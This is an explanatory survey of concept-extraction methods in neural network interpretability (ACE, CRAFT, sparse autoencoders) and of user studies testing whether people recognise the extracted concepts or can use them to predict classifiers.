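# Do extracted concepts help people or downstream tasks? From user studies to sparse autoencoder benchmarks

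## What extracted concepts are and what it would mean for them to help

Concept extraction is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computes. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that researchers often use for experiments, the main list passed from layer to layer holds 512 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). An explanation of the network has to make sense of these numbers because the later layers compute everything from them.

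The obvious way to look for concepts in a network is to take each neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and look for what they share. Sometimes this works, but often the inputs share nothing because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a popular guess about why, known as superposition. The guess is that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern a direction, which is a particular mix of neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlap is manageable because few patterns are present at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also appear when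 a network has enough neurons for all its patterns. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, it still makes sense to look for directions instead of single neurons.

A concept is a recurring pattern in a network's activations, which researchers show to people through examples, a heatmap or a short description. An earlier method, TCAV, could score how much a concept such as "stripes" mattered to a classifier's prediction of "zebra", but users had to supply the pictures of stripes, so they could only test concepts they had already thought of. Concept extraction instead finds patterns from activations alone, without a predefined vocabulary, and leaves naming them until afterwards. The set of directions a method returns is called its dictionary.

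### ACE

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method for explaining image classifiers. ACE explains one class at a time, such as "police van", starting from 50 training images of that class.

1. Cut every image into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments), so that textures, parts and whole objects all have a chance to turn up.
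2. Resize each segment to a full image, fill the gaps with grey, run it through the classifier and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. Keep the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, and throw out clusters that are tiny or come from only a few images.
4. Score each surviving cluster with TCAV: for what fraction of the class's images does the "police van" score rise when one nudges the activations towards the cluster?

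Each surviving cluster is a concept, and the user sees it as a few image pieces. For police vans, the lettering mattered but the asphalt did not, though asphalt is in almost every picture. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random onto a blank canvas, and for 20 of the 100 classes they tried, the classifier gave the right label more than 80% of the time.

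Clustering is the crude part of ACE, because each segment can go into only one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and some lettering. ACE can also return near-duplicates. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents them differently or whether they should be merged.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced the clusters with sums. They collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut these into ordinary rectangular crops, which spares them ACE's grey filling, and stack the activations of the crops into a table A with one row per crop and one column per neuron. No entry of A is negative, since the networks they study set negative activations to zero. Non-negative matrix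 factorisation (NMF) then looks for two much thinner tables, also without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Each column of W is a concept's direction. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry in U or W is negative, concepts can only add together, which tends to produce recognisable parts.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the layer has three neurons, and the dictionary holds a "wheel" direction (1, 2, 0) and a "lettering" direction (0, 1, 3). A crop produces the activations (2, 5, 3). Then

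(2, 5, 3) = 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3)

and the crop contains two units of wheel and one of lettering. In the table, (2, 5, 3) is the crop's row of A and (2, 1) its row of U. The middle neuron is polysemantic. Its value of 5 is four parts wheel and one part lettering, and nobody could tell that from the neuron alone.

For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves for the amount of each concept. It ranks the concepts by how much the network's output varies when their amounts vary (measured with Sobol indices) and draws a heatmap of where each concept appears in the image. If a concept looks muddled, the user can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise again at an earlier layer. In the paper's opening example, a ResNet50 classifier labels an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which pixels mattered, while CRAFT ranks "dirt" and "ski pants"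 as the top two concepts. Ski pants are typical of people clearing snow from a driveway, which helps explain the mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary while using only a few entries at a time. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

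c = ReLU(Mx + b) (the encoder)

x̂ = Mᵀc (the decoder)

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix M, adds an offset b and sets every negative result to zero. What remains is the sparse code c, with one number per dictionary entry. The rows of M are the dictionary's directions, and the decoder adds them up in the amounts given by c, just as in the sum above. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

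‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of M have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and cap the number of active entries instead.

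A feature is one entry of an SAE's dictionary together with its activation on each input. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any structure in activation space that carries a concept, while *Position* (2025), which favours SAEs as a tool of discovery, calls a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept.) To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the text on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes a description. In Cunningham and colleagues' work, for example, GPT-4 described one feature as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". Training does not guarantee that every feature has a good description.

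The training also doesn't guarantee the decomposition a person would choose. Add a third direction to the toy dictionary, (2, 5, 3), and call it "police van". The SAE can now reconstruct the crop perfectly as either two wheels plus one lettering or one police van. Once the directions have equal length, the penalty is about 7.6 for the first and 6.2 for the second, so the SAE uses the police van direction, and the wheel feature stays at zero even though the crop contains a wheel. Real SAEs do something similar, which researchers call feature absorption. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

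### The same problem at a different scale

NMF and the SAE are both forms of dictionary learning, which approximates a table of activations as amounts times directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a single problem of minimising ‖A − UVᵀ‖², where A is the table of activations, U contains the amounts, and V is the dictionary of directions. NMF requires that U and V contain no negative numbers. The SAE requires that a neural network compute U from A, with only a few non-zero entries per row. ACE's clustering is the extreme case, in which each row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also says that the extraction methods differ only in their constraints.

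SAEs differ from earlier methods mostly in scale and in the material they are applied to. ACE starts from 25 clusters per class, and CRAFT uses far fewer concepts than the layer has neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives people outside the companies that own such models SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with between about 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer and 50 or 100 of them active at a time.

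Plain NMF is also awkward to use on language models because their activations can be negative. CRAFT solves a small optimisation problem for each new input, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only a single pass, which matters when there are billions of tokens to process.

SAEs also dropped the restriction to one class. Templeton and colleagues trained on general text, and their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge wherever it comes up, including in photographs. NMF can also run on all classes at once, as Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) do with text classifiers in *ConSim*. ACE and CRAFT end by scoring how much each concept matters to a particular decision, but SAE training involves no decision, so linking a feature to the model's behaviour takes a separate experiment. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that "the loss is only a proxy for what we actually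 care about".

### Three claims about usefulness

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lays down a sensible rule, that an evaluation should match the contribution a paper claims. With extracted concepts the trouble is that "useful" covers at least three claims:

1. People can recognise the concept: they see what its examples have in common, and different people see the same thing.
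2. People can predict or correct the model with it.
3. Some task, such as detecting a property of a text or removing a piece of knowledge from a model, goes better with the concept than without it.

None of these means much without a baseline, which can be a simpler method or no explanation at all. In the ACE study's recognition test, participants did very well at telling a concept's segments from others, but pictures of police vans resemble one another anyway, so a random handful of segments might look coherent too. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also had people choose between a concept's segments and random segments from the same class. For SAEs, the natural baselines are single neurons, random directions and older decompositions. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with these using an automated score, the features scored clearly higher in the early layers but barely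 higher in the last one.

With prediction the danger is a flattering number. A decent classifier is usually right, so a participant who ignores the explanation and just names what is in the picture will predict it fairly well. Participants also learn from watching the classifier's answers, explanation or no explanation. Barez and colleagues therefore define an explanation's utility as a difference:

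P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people make correct predictions 80% of the time with concepts and 78% without them, the concepts have contributed two percentage points. When the task is correcting a model, the same subtraction applies to the number of errors fixed. Asking people whether they found the explanation helpful is no substitute for this comparison, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in the title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

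For tasks, the "without the concept" baseline should be the best simple method with access to the same data. To detect a property in text, for example, someone can collect labelled examples and train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations directly. If the probe does as well as an SAE, the SAE has added nothing to that task, even if its features detect the property.

Success on one of the three claims doesn't guarantee success on the next. Anyone can recognise the asphalt under the police vans, but it tells them next to nothing about what the classifier will do, because the classifier hardly depends on it. Fel and colleagues warn in *CRAFT* that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones the model uses. Better scores on proxy metrics such as reconstruction error don't guarantee more useful concepts either. Poché and colleagues show a case in which one decomposition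 beats another on several such metrics but yields concepts that are less useful for predicting the model. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a large, sparse dictionary with nearly perpendicular directions can meet every structural requirement without matching anything a person would recognise.

Predicting a model's behaviour doesn't by itself produce a better result. Someone who knows that jerseys drive the "basketball" label can predict that the classifier will mislabel a photograph of a jersey hanging in a shop. Fixing the classifier still takes new training data or a change to the network, and a few test photographs of jerseys without a game might have exposed the same fault without concept extraction. Barez and colleagues note that even when researchers have found an internal mechanism and confirmed by experiment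 that it causes a behaviour, they can't necessarily control that behaviour through it.

Success on a task also doesn't show that people understand the model better, because a feature that nobody can describe may still improve a detector. Which claim matters most depends on what one wants from interpretability. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging the field by whether its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, though they say they don't want to play down exploratory work. Recognition is the easiest claim to support, but it counts for little on its own by that standard.

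## Can people recognise an extracted concept?

To find out whether people recognise a concept, researchers need tasks with right answers, such as finding the image that doesn't belong in a set or picking a new image that does. Asking people whether they recognise the concept isn't enough, because almost anyone can invent a story that links nine photographs. Naming tasks have no right answer, but researchers can check whether different people choose the same name.

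### Intruders and names

In an intruder test, participants see several examples of one concept and one image from elsewhere, and pick the odd one out. Ghorbani and colleagues gave about 30 people 34 such questions, with six images in each, and discarded the first four as practice. Of the rest, 15 used concepts from ACE and 15 used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

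ACE scored close to the maximum, but the test was easy. Participants missed fewer than one question in 15 of either kind, so the gap between 99% and 97% means little, and a mediocre method might have scored almost as well. ACE also drops segments far from a cluster's centre, which almost guarantees that the remaining examples look alike.

Participants saw four segments from a concept and four random segments from the same class, and had to pick the more meaningful group. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But this test is easy, since a cluster that mixed wheels with headlights would probably also beat random segments.

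Participants then described the group they had chosen in one word. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% of participants used the most frequent word or a synonym of it, and the two most frequent words covered 77% of the answers. It's hard to say whether 56% is high, because there is no baseline. People shown random pieces of police vans might also agree fairly often on a word, such as "van". The disagreement between "person" and "face" also matters because, although both words fit the pictures, they lead to different guesses about what the network will do with a photograph of somebody's back.

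Fel and colleagues made the intruder harder to find when they tested CRAFT. Participants saw five crops from the same class, and the intruder belonged to a different concept of that class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Participants did the task with both concepts and their sub-concepts, to test whether splitting a concept makes it clearer.

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
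| 36 machine learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| 37 lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% |

People recognised CRAFT's concepts well enough to find the intruder about two thirds of the time. Splitting the concepts improved this slightly, and the gain was statistically significant for lay people (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18).

In another task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group that suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and lay people 75%. A sub-concept is a narrower selection from the same crops, so its members will tend to resemble any crop inside it more closely. The task confirms that crops in the smaller groups are more alike, but someone could answer every question correctly without being able to tell what either group stands for, so this may not be stronger evidence of recognition than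 the intruder result.

Newer studies still use much the same tasks. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) put 18 questions to each of 72 people. Participants found intruders, named concepts and, given four images of a concept, picked a fifth that matched. The wrong options for the fifth image came from other concepts in the same dictionary. The concepts came from a classifier that learns them during training, whereas ACE and CRAFT extract theirs from a finished network. Participants did better with these concepts than with those of BotCL, an earlier classifier of the same kind. The largest gains were 25% at finding intruders and 64% at completing sets.

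One of their sample questions shows a weakness of all intruder tests. The intruder is the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a participant who thinks the concept is "not birds" and one who thinks it is "light fur" will both answer correctly.

### Predicting which image activates a neuron

A stricter test is whether people can tell how the network will respond to an image they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used methods from psychophysics, in which researchers measure what people perceive from their answers to many controlled trials. They tested single neurons rather than extracted concepts, but later studies of concepts borrowed their design.

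Their network was Inception V1, an image classifier that applies each neuron at every position in the picture. They averaged over the positions to get one activation per image. They wanted to know whether feature visualisation helps people. This popular technique starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a neuron as strongly as possible, which produces strange, dreamlike pictures. As a baseline they used ordinary photographs. A trial went like this:

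1. The researchers rank 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activate one neuron.
2. They put nine reference images that activate it strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. The reference images are photographs in one condition and synthetic images in another. In a third condition there are none.
3. Between the two panels they show two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking.
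4. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the neuron strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
5. The screen shows the right answer, and the next trial begins.

The score is the percentage of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%. In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network worked through 45 neurons. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, the baseline, and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without references they were close to 50%, so they needed the references to identify the strongly activating photograph. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

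A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them lay people, gave the same ordering, and experts did no better than lay people. With a single strongly activating image as the only reference, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% or 65% for synthetic images. In the first experiment, people did only slightly better on neurons picked because they looked easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This gives some reassurance that the results don't depend on cherry-picked neurons.

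Borowski and colleagues say they designed the task to get the best possible performance out of people. Of the two photographs in the middle, one activates the neuron about as strongly as any image does and the other barely activates it, so participants only have to tell these extremes apart. Even then, a correct answer didn't always reflect a clear idea of the neuron. After looking through the trials, Borowski and colleagues write that they are "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

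Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test nine vision models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. For each model, 30 different people judged each neuron.

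With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and synthetic images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. People can therefore do this task fairly well with plain neurons, so an extracted concept is an improvement only if it raises accuracy above about 80%.

That 80% depends heavily on the extreme photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but replaced the photographs in the middle with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activation, a level that only one image in a hundred exceeds. People's accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and close to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The neurons that people had found easiest weren't reliably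 the ones they could still recognise in the harder version.

A neuron may respond to one pattern at its very highest activations and to another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single one that tapers off smoothly. This makes the two-pattern explanation less likely, though two patterns could still blend into one smooth curve. A simpler explanation is that people learn what the images that most strongly activate a neuron look like, but not much about the rest of its behaviour. The same could happen with concepts, since ACE, CRAFT and most SAE tools also introduce a concept through its strongest examples.

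Such studies are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the participants with a measure of image similarity. The measure matched people's choices well only in early layers.

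### Neurons against dictionary elements

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, people should do better with the directions in a dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They recruited 481 people online for three experiments, and 392 passed the practice and attention checks. Each person did 40 trials of the task with two panels and two photographs in the middle. Some people saw only neurons and others only dictionary elements.

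The comparison needed matched pairs. For ResNet50, the researchers started from 80 neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues had used, spread over 43 layers. For each neuron they did the following:

1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Run CRAFT on the activations that these images produce in the neuron's layer, with a dictionary of ten elements.
3. Keep the element that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
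4. Take the neuron's 2,500 strongest and 400 weakest images and rank them again, this time by how much of the chosen element they contain.

If the neuron responds to both wheels and lettering, the element chosen as its partner should isolate whichever is more common among the neuron's top images. Participants then saw reference images for either the neuron or its partner.

In Experiment I, people chose correctly 83.5% of the time with dictionary elements and 78.8% with neurons. The neuron figure is close to the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for ResNet50 with somewhat different neurons and participants. But Colin and colleagues noticed a shortcut in some trials, which they call a semantic confound. If the weakly activating panel is full of monkeys and one of the photographs in the middle is a monkey, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the strongly activating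 images have in common.

For Experiment II, the researchers tried to remove it. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating images and searched the 400 most weakly activating images for nine with the same labels. Where they couldn't find enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Both panels then showed similar kinds of thing, so participants had to work out the pattern. This matching worked for all but one unit, which the researchers dropped from both conditions. Experiment III repeated the controlled version with VGG16, another image classifier, and 80 neurons from 11 of its layers.

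| Experiment | Network | Semantic control | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 4.4 |

People were more accurate with dictionary elements in all three comparisons, and each gap is statistically significant. The control widened the gap for ResNet50, so the shortcut doesn't seem to explain the advantage. Because guessing already gives 50%, the accuracy gaps understate the difference in how often people saw the pattern. If we crudely assume that a person either sees the pattern or guesses, 85.1% accuracy means people saw it in about 70% of trials, and 76.2% means about 52%.

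The advantage of dictionary elements over neurons grew with depth. Colin and colleagues correlated accuracy with layer depth and found correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16 for dictionary elements. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even for dictionary elements, depth was a poor guide to how easily people recognised a particular element, since a correlation of 0.35 means that depth accounts for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

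The choice between neurons and dictionary elements also changed which network looked better. With neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equal, at 76.2% and 77.1%. With dictionary elements ResNet50 was ahead, 85.1% to 81.5%. Colin and colleagues think that ResNet50 has more superposition, which makes its neurons look worse than the patterns behind them. To check, they measured how far each element d concentrates on a few of the layer's n neurons:

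H = (√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 if the direction is a single neuron and 0 if it spreads evenly over all of them. For the toy "wheel" direction (1, 2, 0), the sum is 3 and the length is about 2.24, so H is about 0.53. H averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. ResNet50's elements spread over more neurons on average, as the superposition account predicts, but we can't determine the cause from only two networks that also differ in many other ways.

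The main weakness of the study is how it chose its elements. Each was the most common of ten in a dictionary fitted to the images that most strongly activated a single neuron. Someone who runs CRAFT on a whole class, or trains an SAE on a whole layer, gets a long list of elements without this selection, and many of them may be less clear. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for full layers to future work. They also looked through the controlled trials and judged that these had only partly removed the shortcut.

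There is less human evidence for language models. Colin and colleagues mention a 2023 comparison in which a single author rated 162 neurons and dictionary elements and found the dictionary elements much clearer. That author saw examples from across each element's range of activation, which avoids the problem with extreme examples, but the ratings are still the opinion of one person who had a stake in the result.

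### Beating chance with uninformative images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026), several of the same researchers then measured how far people can get by elimination. They took trials for two of the models in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the panel of weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about what the neuron responds to, so participants should have had to guess.

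For ResNet-50, 62 people chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, 46 people did so in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both figures are significantly above 50%. The task's real baseline is therefore higher than chance, and it differs between models.

Correcting for baselines can change how models rank. Zimmermann and colleagues found scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. That conclusion depends on how the scores are corrected. As a fraction of the possible improvement over its baseline, each model scores almost the same, with 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference on this task can't be interpreted until someone has measured the baselines.

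It also somewhat weakens the comparison between neurons and dictionary elements, because the largest gap was 8.9 points and elimination alone added 10 points for ResNet-50's neurons. The semantic control should have made elimination harder, but the test with uninformative images covered only neurons, so it doesn't show how much elimination helps with dictionary elements.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

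Colin and colleagues dropped the two photographs and instead gave people tasks that they couldn't solve by elimination. They used these tasks to test SAE features from six vision transformers. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on images with class labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

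For each model, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer, with 3,840 features for the small ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. They also trained a simple classifier on top of each model. For one photograph from each of 559 broad categories, they then picked the three features that mattered most to that classifier's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. The sample is fairer than a hand-picked one, and it leaves out features that hardly affect the classifier.

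Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each one. In the click task, they got a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. In the description task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

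To score a click, the researchers compare it with the feature's heatmap for the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score s is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the feature is active in one small bright spot. The spot pulls the average up, so perhaps 80% of pixels lie below it and m = 0.8. A click on a pixel that is more active than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click on a pixel that is more active than only 60% of them scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375.

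A score of 0.5 is what someone gets for clicking a pixel of average activation, although Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 for this heatmap and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. So scores aren't quite comparable across features, and those for features with small bright spots are a little too low. The score also doesn't correct for people's habits. Someone who always clicks the main object will do well whenever the feature is there, whether or not they understood it.

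The descriptions get two scores. For plausibility, an image-and-text model measures how well a description matches crops around the feature's strongest activation in the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions and crops average 0.19 on this scale, and the highest scores are around 0.35. For agreement, a language model measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. These are the median scores:

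| Model | Training | Click score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
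| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could usually point to roughly the right place, even for the worst model. ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility scores were close, but ViT-B stayed first and SigLIP last among the five models of that size when the researchers rescored the descriptions with six other image-and-text models.

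The click scores are less robust because they depend on the heatmap method. With a second method, the same clicks gave ViT-B 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP scored poorly with both methods. The click task is only weak evidence that features from DINOv3 and CLIP are harder to recognise.

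Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, yet they did worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. A study that only asked people how well they understood each feature would have ranked DINOv2 first. Confidence is therefore a poor way to compare models, although Zimmermann and colleagues found that within most models, people's more confident answers were more often right when the references were photographs.

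Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that predict how recognisable a feature is. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. Its rank correlation with the click score was 0.91. The scoring is harsher on localised features, so it doesn't explain this correlation. Models whose representation of broad similarity matched people's also did better, with a correlation of 0.84 on one dataset, though the 0.71 on another wasn't significant.

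All of these correlations rest on six models, so one unusual model can change them considerably. The small number matters even more for the paper's claim that recognisability is unrelated to a model's capability. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with the click score, and image segmentation performance had a correlation of −0.77 with plausibility (p = 0.07). Neither is statistically significant with six models, but both would be unsurprising if more capable models did have features that are harder to recognise. Colin and colleagues list the small number of models as a limitation, and add that properties such as locality and human-like similarity may vary together.

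Reconstruction error would have been a poor guide to these scores. SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its model's activations best, explaining 90% of their variance, but SigLIP came last or close to last on every score. The SAE for ViT-B explained only 72%. The study didn't test people on individual neurons, so it doesn't show whether people recognise SAE features better than the neurons they are supposed to replace.

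### Recognisable concepts that matter little

The asphalt under the police vans was easy to recognise but hardly affected the classifier, so importance has to be measured separately. When Colin and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary elements, they estimated importance by multiplying an element's strength by how steeply the class score changes with it. In ResNet50, people recognised dictionary elements much more easily than their partner neurons, but the two didn't differ significantly in importance. In VGG16, the elements were slightly more important.

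Ghorbani and colleagues separately tested whether ACE's concepts were important to the classifier. When they removed the five highest-scoring concepts from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, it got more than 80% of those images wrong. This supports ACE's ranking of concepts by importance, but gives no reason to think that a concept matters because people find it easy to name.

A recognisable SAE feature may be partly an accident of training. In the 2026 study, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model from a different random start and looked for a reasonably close match to each original feature. They found one for 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. When they kept only the features with a match, CLIP's click score fell from 79.7 to 76.4, so people had recognised the unmatched features at least as well as the matched ones.

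Even a clear and important concept may not help people predict what the model will do. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts on three tasks, and the concepts helped people predict a classifier's answers in only two.

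## Do concepts help people predict a classifier?

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for an input they haven't seen before. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing explanations of it. The person has to predict the model's answer even when it is wrong, so the right prediction for the photograph of the astronaut on the Moon is "shovel", because that is the classifier's answer.

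### Keeping the explanation out of the test

To test whether explanations help people predict a classifier, a study should show them explanations of some inputs and then ask them to predict the classifier's output on other inputs, without explanations. An explanation shown during prediction can reveal the answer. If a method drew a green frame around every picture the classifier calls a wolf, people would soon predict the classifier perfectly without learning anything about how it works. LIME, a popular method that lists the words or variables behind a prediction, has a similar problem because it also displays an estimate of the model's output.

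Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built such a test for text and tables. One of their classifiers judged whether a film review was positive, and the other guessed from personal data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Their participants were 32 students with some background in computer science or statistics, who went through four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
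2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves. In a second version of the test, people saw the explanation for one input and predicted what the model would do with an edited copy of that input.

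Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, none based on extracted concepts, and collected 2,166 predictions. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11 percentage points, and explanations that point to a similar known example raised accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10. No explanation clearly helped with film reviews, but the margins of error were around 10 points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

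Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings didn't predict whether people then got the answer right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a weak link is still possible.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) also hid explanations during testing and found no clear improvement in how well people predicted classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, people correctly predicted 53.1% of its answers without explanations and 54.5% after training with the weights. People still learned something useful from the weights. When editing new reviews to make the model less confident, those who had seen the weights lowered its confidence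 by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for those who had not.

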